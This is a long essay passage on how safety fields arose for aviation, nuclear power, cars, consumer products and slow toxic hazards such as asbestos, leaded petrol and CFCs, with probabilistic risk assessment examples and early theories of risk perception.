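Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could put an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive.

This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. An extra pilot on the flight deck told the crew to switch off the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, whereas United had at least reported its near miss in 1974. The next crew therefore lacked a fact that could have helped them identify the problem. They took off in the same aircraft the next day and countered MCAS more than 20 times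 before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash with the same cause killed another 157, bringing the total to 346.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's design and lack of openness, and an FAA that had come to serve the company it regulated. Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, and Boeing employees did some of the certification work. FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*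 (2020).

Regulators had delegated work to manufacturers before the MAX. De Havilland's own inspectors checked the Comet under the Board's supervision, and the court rejected a proposal to replace them because it thought a producer had to be responsible for its product. But the Board shared de Havilland's mistaken belief about fatigue, and candour would not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about. With the MAX, the danger of relying on a single sensor was easy to understand, and Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the people who needed to judge it. More research would have helped little unless independent experts could see the design and overrule the company.

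Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid a crash, and the grounding cost it billions of dollars. But it faced daily pressure to keep to its production schedule, while the damage from an accident was uncertain and would come later. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after two crashes in five months.

Aviation therefore has a strong safety field even though the technology is not general and its harms, apart from deaths, are reversible. Regulators can ground a faulty aircraft type within days, and a flaw in an airliner does not spread to hospitals or banks. Trial and error has worked in aviation, and the safety field grew up largely to support it, because no single airline or manufacturer has enough accidents to learn from on its own. This is a good reason to pool investigations of any technology whose accidents are visible and that society can survive. It is a much weaker reason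 to found a field for a technology that has not yet had an accident, since aviation's best methods depend on wreckage, survivors or near misses to study.

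## Nuclear power, 1947 to today

Aviation investigators learned from crashes, but reactors had to be made safe before any accident happened. In 1947 the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the country's reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee to judge their designs. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired it for six years, later explained its reasoning in an account quoted in *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). He said that an error in making a car might kill up to ten people and an error in planning an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but an error that released a reactor's radioactive contents could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic."

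The danger comes from the radioactive fragments left after uranium atoms split. They go on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so operators can't make a reactor safe just by switching it off. If nothing carries this heat away, the fuel melts and can release the fragments.

The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should be based on experience, and concluded that nobody could set them because there was almost no experience to draw on. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The remaining members asked each designer to imagine the worst plausible accident and show that the reactor could prevent or withstand it. If the committee could think of a worse one, the designer had to try again. By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report covering the reactor, its site, the local weather and the people living nearby.

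The worst plausible accident soon became known as the "maximum credible accident", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. The world's first civilian reactor, which started up on a North Carolina campus in 1953, went through this process. Its designers chose a type in which a runaway chain reaction would largely check itself. The method's weak point was judging which accidents were credible. The committee needed some idea of an accident's probability to rule it out, but it had no figures.

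### The worst case and who would pay for it

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating it. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) places this conflict at the centre of the agency's later troubles. The companies wanted protection from lawsuits before they built any reactors. Congress asked how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 report, WASH-740.

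Brookhaven's researchers imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped into the air. Depending on the weather, this release would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion of damage. The researchers called these figures rough approximations and refused to set an upper limit.

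They also asked reactor experts to estimate the chance of a major release. Many declined. The others gave estimates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, but the report warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

Insurers also had no accident statistics, so they set high premiums and promised to return much of the money after ten years if there were no large losses. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government limited its liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a limit and provided up to $500 million of public money on top of private insurance. WASH-740's worst-case damage estimate was 14 times that sum. The law deliberately created the kind of gap in liability that Shavell later described, so much of the pressure to be careful had to come from the AEC's reviewers instead of from lawsuits.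 In the same act, Congress made the safeguards committee permanent and ordered it to publish its reports.

### Guessing the odds

In 1964 Congress asked for an update of WASH-740, hoping for more reassuring results. But reactors had grown, and the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident, neither of which the AEC published. One contractor could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other estimate was so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident.

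Estimates for a single type of failure differed even more. In 1969 a consultant warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. AEC staff put the chance of the shutdown system failing at about one in 1,000. General Electric put it at one in 400 trillion, apparently because its engineers multiplied the chances of many separate failures. But a manufacturing defect had already disabled all the shutdown relays at a West German reactor at once.

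By then the AEC had to consider how likely a severe accident was. It had relied on the containment, a sealed building around the reactor, to hold in any radioactive material that escaped. In 1966 its advisers realised that if the core of a large new reactor melted, it might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment too. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote that from then on they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

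In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a way to use such numbers. He plotted the probability of each accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, instead of dividing accidents into credible and incredible, and drew a line that no design should cross. If only expected harm mattered, an accident ten times larger would have to be ten times rarer. Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to require large accidents to be rarer still. Technologies A and B from the earlier example, which are equal on the single-number measure of risk, would not be equal on his curve.

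### How a fault tree works

The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to properly estimate the odds of a reactor accident. He combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the parts and mistakes that could cause it. Bell Labs had created fault trees in 1962 for American missiles. The two diagrams form the core of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to provide data.

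In a simplified example, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail or if someone has left a water valve shut. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, and the valve is wrongly shut once in 10,000. The analyst multiplies the chances of two failures if both must happen and adds them if either is enough. Adding is accurate when both chances are small.

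Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire where their cables run together. The chance of losing both is then 0.001 from shared causes (a tenth of 0.01) plus 0.00008 from separate ones (0.009 squared).

| Event | Pumps fail independently | One pump failure in ten is shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Valve wrongly shut | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
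| Emergency cooling fails | 0.0002 | 0.00118 |
| Pipe breaks and cooling fails, per year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 850,000 |

The shared cause makes a core meltdown about six times more likely. It also means that adding pumps barely helps. If failures were independent, a third pump would cut the chance of losing every pump from one in 10,000 to one in a million. With the shared cause, the chance stays at about one in 1,000 no matter how many pumps the owner adds, unless the owner moves the cables.

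### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year across the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that the chance of one that soon killed 1,000 people or more was one in 100 million per reactor per year.

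By then, American commercial reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the 3/*n* rule, that record could rule out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower, and only analysis supported the difference.

Some of the AEC's leaders had wanted the study to reassure the public and expected it to confirm the common belief that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft instead calculated the chance as one in 17,000, almost 60 times higher. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

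The summary was more reassuring. In it, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and, after complaints from Congress, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found the statistics poor, the treatment of failures with a shared cause inadequate and the summary misleading.

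In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables and disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. Seven of the eleven valves that controlled the pressure failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, because the tank of compressed air they shared had run out, but Rasmussen's team treated their failure as a matter of chance when estimating how close the plant had come to disaster. Lewis's group compared this to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank of gas, then calculating a 15% chance that it would go 500 miles on the next one. The plant's workers saved the reactor by improvising, a possibility no fault tree had included.

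In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement that withdrew support for the summary and said the commission no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The industry's research institute replied, in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the figures probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objected that later risk assessments assumed plants obeyed the safety rules, even though plants reported more than a thousand violations a year.

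### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened, then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment held, and most later studies found no detectable effect on local people's health.

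The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked among the main risks. Six months earlier, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect that finding. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant and the operators had made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for a warning to be sent to other plants, but nobody sent one.

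After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better control rooms, training and emergency plans. It also returned to probabilistic risk assessment, and in 1988 it told operators to look for weak points at every plant. The nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and rate each plant and give the results to its managers in confidence. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board and recommends it as a model for AI companies, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that firms cooperated because one firm's bad performance could destroy confidence in all of them. American reactors ran much more reliably in the following decades, but it is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because there were also new rules and new owners.

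On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with safety systems switched off when the power surged and blew reactor 4 apart. In this design, losing cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, and the control rods could briefly add power as they went in. Soviet specialists had seen signs of both faults at other plants, but the operators had not been properly warned. The reactor had no containment building of the Western kind.

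About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of the radiation. Some estimates for all of Europe run to tens of thousands of deaths. The authorities moved about 350,000 people from their homes. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and in 1989 operators from East and West founded a world association that took INPO's inspections abroad.

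The third accident was a large shared-cause failure. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators and switchboards. The cores of three reactors melted. Lewis's group had put tsunamis on its list of shared causes in 1978, and in 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the plant's defences were designed for less than six metres.

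Japan has attributed one death to the radiation. More than 2,000 people in the region, most of them old, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement. Japan created a more independent regulator, and American plants had to keep portable pumps and generators ready in case they lost all power.

### The estimate against the record

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about one melt would be expected. Three accidents have melted the cores of five reactors, which is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years and one melted core per 4,000. Some early and experimental reactors also suffered core damage, and counting them would raise both rates.

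If the estimate were right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%, which is low enough to cast doubt on the estimate but not to disprove it. Counting the five melted reactors as independent accidents would lower the chance to about 0.4%, but three of them melted because of the same tsunami. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Fukushima's were boiling-water reactors of an American type, but Chernobyl's was a very different design.

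The United States has had one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 22%. The timing fits that rate less well, because Three Mile Island happened after only about 400 reactor-years, and the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. There have been none in the roughly 4,600 reactor-years since. By the 3/*n* rule, this rules out rates above about one in 1,500, so even half a century of American experience is too little to confirm the study's rate.

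Estimates of nuclear accident risk depend on how much weight statisticians give to old accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a method that gives more weight to recent years and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted all accidents that cost more than $20 million. The rate of these accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, but the decline is little guide to the worst accidents, because Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost more than all the others combined.

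Rasmussen's overall estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is quite good for a first attempt, given that earlier expert estimates had spanned many powers of ten. The method was better at ranking dangers than at estimating their total, and engineers need the ranking to decide what to fix.

### Did the caution save lives or cost them?

*Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that coal in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The research site Our World in Data puts nuclear power at 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Coal's death rate depends on how clean the plants are, and Chernobyl's death toll is disputed. But reactors have produced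 about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 30,000 deaths would be 0.3 per terawatt-hour. Nuclear power would have to have killed about 2.5 million people to match coal's rate.

One reading is that the safety field kept nuclear power's death rates low. Supporters of this reading can point to containment buildings. In the 1960s General Electric wanted regulators to relax the containment requirements in return for more reliable emergency cooling. The Atomic Energy Commission softened some of its wording but refused the trade. At Three Mile Island the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity in. Chernobyl had no such building. The two reactors differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Even so, death rates recorded with the field in place can't show how dangerous reactors would have been without it.

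The other reading is that people overrated the danger and that caution led to more deaths by favouring coal. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, and coal plants making the same electricity would kill about 190 people a year. If a reactor melted down once in 4,000 years and every meltdown killed 10,000 people, both pessimistic assumptions, the expected toll would be 2.5 deaths a year. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, coal filled much of the gap. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra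 deaths a year.

The second reading is right that coal has killed far more people than nuclear power, without any single disaster. Teller was also right that an accident could endanger a city, since the people of Pripyat, beside Chernobyl, had to leave for good. It is harder to blame the safety field for the continued use of coal. New rules did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially after 1979. But American utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, when growth in demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and it was governments that closed working reactors after Fukushima.

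The field's effect on public fear, which psychologists later linked to dread of catastrophe, is just as hard to isolate. Opponents of nuclear power relied on WASH-740, which projected thousands of deaths from a major accident but gave no agreed estimate of its likelihood. Rasmussen's study provided an estimate and ranked reactors among the smallest risks Americans faced, yet public support for nuclear power kept falling through the 1970s.

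## Cars, household products and toxic materials, 1965 to today

Reactors have a safety field because a single accident could do great harm. Accidents with household products rarely kill more than a few people at a time, but together they harm a great many each year. In June 1970 the National Commission on Product Safety, a temporary body created by Congress, reported that accidents with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. It put the cost at more than $5.5 billion. The commission's chairman, Arnold Elkind, presented the findings at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970).

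Cars did about as much damage as household products. In *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (1958), the lawyer Ralph Nader put the yearly toll at about 40,000 deaths, at least 110,000 permanent disabilities and $5 billion in direct costs. By 1965 the deaths had risen to about 49,000, according to Time. Congress created a regulator for each, but a dedicated research field grew up only around cars, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference.

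### Why toasters and ladders have no field

The commission's examples had little in common. Glass doors injured about 150,000 people a year because ordinary glass breaks into jagged shards. Vaporizers heated water to about 180°F (82°C), and small children tipped them over. Some furniture polish was 95% petroleum distillate, coloured like a soft drink and sold with an ordinary screw cap. Children who drank it died of chemical pneumonia. Rotary lawnmowers injured about 140,000 people a year.

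Most of these victims needed treatment at once, and they or their parents could usually name the product. Many of the remedies were cheap and already known, such as safety glass or a cap that a toddler can't open. But knowing how to glaze a door doesn't help someone design a vaporizer. A researcher who specialised in toasters could teach little to one who specialised in ladders, and both might soon run out of problems. Public health researchers study falls, burns and poisonings in general, which makes better use of what such accidents have in common.

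Manufacturers mainly lacked a motive to make products safer. Elkind told the senators that firms assumed safety does not sell, and that the prevailing opinion was that injured customers were to blame for misusing products. Voluntary standards required a consensus, so the least responsible firms could keep them weak. Lawsuits increasingly compensated victims but seldom led manufacturers to change their designs.

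The commission therefore asked for a permanent regulator, which it expected to cost $10 million a year from the third year. Elkind estimated that the commission's plan would prevent about 15% of the injuries and deaths, within a range of 10% to 20%. That would save 4,500 lives a year, at about $2,200 of the regulator's budget per life. Few research programmes could match that figure, although manufacturers would also have had to pay for safer designs.

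Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972. Its temporary predecessor had found no good source of data on injuries, so it tested a system in which hospitals near Washington and Memphis reported cases by touch-tone telephone. The permanent system now covers emergency departments at about 100 hospitals. Staff record the product, the injury, the patient's age and a short account of what happened. The hospitals are a random sample, so if one represents 50 hospitals, each injury there counts as 50 in the national estimate. When injuries from a product rise, investigators can follow up individual cases and look for a defect.

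These records show that a product was involved in an injury, but not whether it was at fault. A fall from a sound ladder looks much like a fall from a broken one until somebody investigates. The system is also nearly useless for a disease that appears 20 years after exposure.

The CPSC now covers about 15,000 product categories. Consumer Reports found that the agency's full-time staff had fallen from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459 in 2026, according to Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*. That is about one employee for every 33 categories. The agency replied that it had issued a record number of recalls. It lost its quorum in 2025 after President Trump removed three commissioners, and regained it only in September 2026, as announced in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Elkind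 had wanted an independent agency because he thought officials would otherwise neglect product safety, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the commissioners of such agencies from dismissal.

Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on the Nomination*, put the cost of deaths, injuries and property damage from consumer products at more than $1 trillion a year. This is roughly 20 times the 1970 figure, adjusted for inflation. The agency reports that injuries have declined since its founding, so most of the increase probably comes from counting more kinds of loss and valuing them more highly.

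### From careless drivers to dangerous cars

For decades, most road safety advice was about drivers. Nader recalled in his foreword to the *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report* (2021) that society had offered little beyond telling people to drive carefully and not to drink. A few researchers instead asked why some people survived violent impacts. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in 1917, studied people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the human body can withstand very large forces if something spreads them over enough of the body's surface and makes the stop more gradual.

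In a frontal crash, any car stops first, and an unbelted occupant keeps moving until he hits the inside of it. A seat belt or padded dashboard softens the blow whether the driver was drunk, tired or unlucky. Unlike household products, cars injure people in the same few ways, so what a laboratory learns about protecting the chest in one model is useful for all of them.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) helped persuade Congress to authorise federal safety standards for cars in 1966. William Haddon, a public-health doctor, became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and later ran a research institute funded by insurers. He divided a crash into three phases and asked what the person, the vehicle and the surroundings contributed to each.

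Suppose a 19-year-old leaves a bar, takes a wet bend too fast, skids off the road and hits a pole. The steering column crushes his chest, and an ambulance takes 40 minutes to reach him. Haddon's matrix would look like this:

| Phase | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Drunk and driving too fast | Worn tyres, no stability control | Sharp bend, no warning sign |
| During the crash | Not wearing a seat belt | Rigid steering column | Solid pole close to the road |
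| After the crash | Bleeding heavily | Door jammed shut | Ambulance 40 minutes away |

Telling the driver to be careful addresses only the first of the nine cells, which may be the hardest to change. Even if he drives drunk and skids off the road, he could survive because the steering column collapses or the pole he hits snaps at its base. The matrix helps researchers find such options, but they still have to measure which ones save the most lives for the money.

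They can do this for cars because there are so many crashes, but somebody has to collect the data. In 1975 Congress's Technology Assessment Board reported that NHTSA had spent $15.8 million on crash data in three years and that the data were still inadequate. NHTSA's records of every fatal crash on American public roads begin that year.

In 1966, US traffic crashes killed about 5.5 people per 100 million vehicle miles. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10, with 36,640 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died over the distance Americans drove in 2025. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, but the first quarter is usually the safest. The decline has not been steady, since the rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again.

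Researchers disagree about how much of this the safety field achieved. The death rate had been falling for decades before 1966, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Studies of single devices are better evidence than the overall trend. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that wearing a lap and shoulder belt lowers the chance of dying in a crash by about 45%. Cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had 42% fewer fatalities. If the two effects are independent, a driver with both has about a third of the original risk (0.55 × 0.58 = 0.32). The injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson, who did the research ISHN reported, also credited measures that changed drivers' behaviour, namely drunk-driving laws and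 stricter licensing of teenagers.

Road-safety researchers have more than 36,000 deaths a year to count, so they can learn from the totals, as researchers on technology A could. They can also judge driverless cars by the same measure of harm per mile.

### Harms that took decades to appear

Asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) harmed people long after they left the factory. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, includes case studies of all three and compares the first credible warning of each hazard with what officials did about it.

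Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. A year later, a patient told a London doctor that ten people had worked in his room when he started and only he was still alive. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the patient's story, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*. Two government inspectors later examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, compared with none of those employed for less than four years. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two firms or individuals under them in the next 37 years.

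Cancer was harder to trace because it took longer to appear. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers exposed to asbestos for at least 20 years had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. But the factory had since reduced its dust, so the cancers reflected the old conditions. Finding out whether the new conditions were safe would take about another 20 years, by which time they would have changed again. Smoking also made the effect of asbestos harder to isolate. In a later study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but together they multiplied it by more than 50. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appeared on average about 40 years after first exposure.

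Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use, in 1998, a century after Deane's warning. Officials had acted on asbestosis in 1931, and the strong evidence on mesothelioma dates from 1960, so they did not ignore the evidence for the whole century. Even so, Gee and Greenberg expected past exposure to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over about 35 years.

The company that wanted to sell leaded petrol also controlled much of the early research on it. General Motors added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked whether this might endanger the public. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley answered that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had done experiments. General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. *Lead in petrol 'makes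 the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that the bureau had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" and submit its drafts to the manufacturer for approval. The bureau's reassuring report came out in 1924, while workers making the additive were dying of lead poisoning. Other scientists objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public noticed. For decades almost all the research came from the industry or people it paid. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Needleman and Gee put the gap between Henderson's warning and the phase-out in the United States and Europe at 50 to 70 years. Needleman was a party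 to this dispute. He had found in 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Health research was only part of the reason for the phase-out. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits, as the Oxford Lead Symposium notes.

Midgley also helped invent CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer, but patients could not have traced their disease to spray cans. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production,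 in 1987. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, a much shorter delay than for lead or asbestos, partly because atmospheric scientists had their own instruments and could publish without the manufacturers' permission. The ozone layer is still recovering, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic hole to close until about the 2060s.

### Counting false alarms

The warning proved right in every case in the 2001 volume, so readers cannot use those cases to judge how often to believe a new warning. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter on false alarms to fill that gap, and accepted only four of the 88 alleged cases as false alarms.

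In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of how Europe uses precaution, objected that the definition leaves out scares that never led to regulation. One example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classed the claim as an "unregulated alarm", but frightened parents left their children unvaccinated. The objection is fair if the question is how much harm false alarms do, but it is weaker against the chapter's narrower claim about needless regulation.

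The sociologist Allan Mazur counted public alarms instead of regulations. Of 31 American alarms from 1948 to 1971, he judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That makes 42% of them false, compared with under 5% in the European count. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from officials or campaigners, which is some reason to fund such research before deciding what to ban.

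In one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, officials skipped the cheaper step. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and President Ford ordered vaccination of the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but officials feared they couldn't then distribute it in time. The pandemic never came, and some of the 40 million people they vaccinated died as a result of the vaccine.

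### When the total is still unknown

Products that cause slow, untraceable harm need research more than lawnmowers do, but that doesn't mean every toxic material needs its own field. Epidemiologists, toxicologists and atmospheric chemists uncovered most of the damage from lead, asbestos and CFCs, using methods that apply to many substances. They needed funding from sources other than the manufacturers, as well as access to the evidence. Lead research could draw on existing disciplines, while cars gave specialists decades of related problems to work on.

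A yearly total of deaths and injuries is also a poor way to choose which dangers to study, because the total for a slow harm is unknown until researchers study it. By 1925, leaded petrol was known to have killed about a dozen factory workers. An official who ranked products by recorded deaths and injuries would have put it far below stepladders. Few cars used leaded petrol at the time, and alternatives such as ethanol were available.

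## Theories of hazardous technology, 1969–1993

Recorded deaths are an inadequate guide to which technologies to study, since they would have ranked leaded petrol below stepladders. From 1969, scholars in several disciplines proposed other signs of danger that they hoped would work for any technology. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had led the development of nuclear reactors before becoming a dean at the University of California, began with the risks people already accepted.

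### How much risk people accept

Starr's method, now called revealed preferences, infers what people want from what they have done. For each activity, he compared the risk of death with the benefit in dollars. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out his two assumptions: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that those patterns last long enough to guide future decisions.

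Chauncey Starr's "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969) suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. It also suggested that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data, this pattern disappeared. Each doubling of benefit came with about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on only three points (cars, airliners and electric power) after they left out natural disasters, which have no benefit to plot. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on where one measured it. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another plausible method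 gave $100.

Otway and Cohen still thought that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk. This fits the idea that external harm needs special attention, because its victims did not choose the risk. But past behaviour cannot show which risks people would have accepted if they had known about them. For example, drivers bought leaded petrol for decades without knowing that it harmed children.

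### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed a decade of this work. In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic group), college students and professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Four of the results were:

| | League members | Students | Experts |
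|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Home appliances | 29 | 27 | 22 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, but the other groups' did not. To find out what else mattered, Slovic's group had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether the harm is delayed and whether those exposed can control it. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. Two factors accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings.

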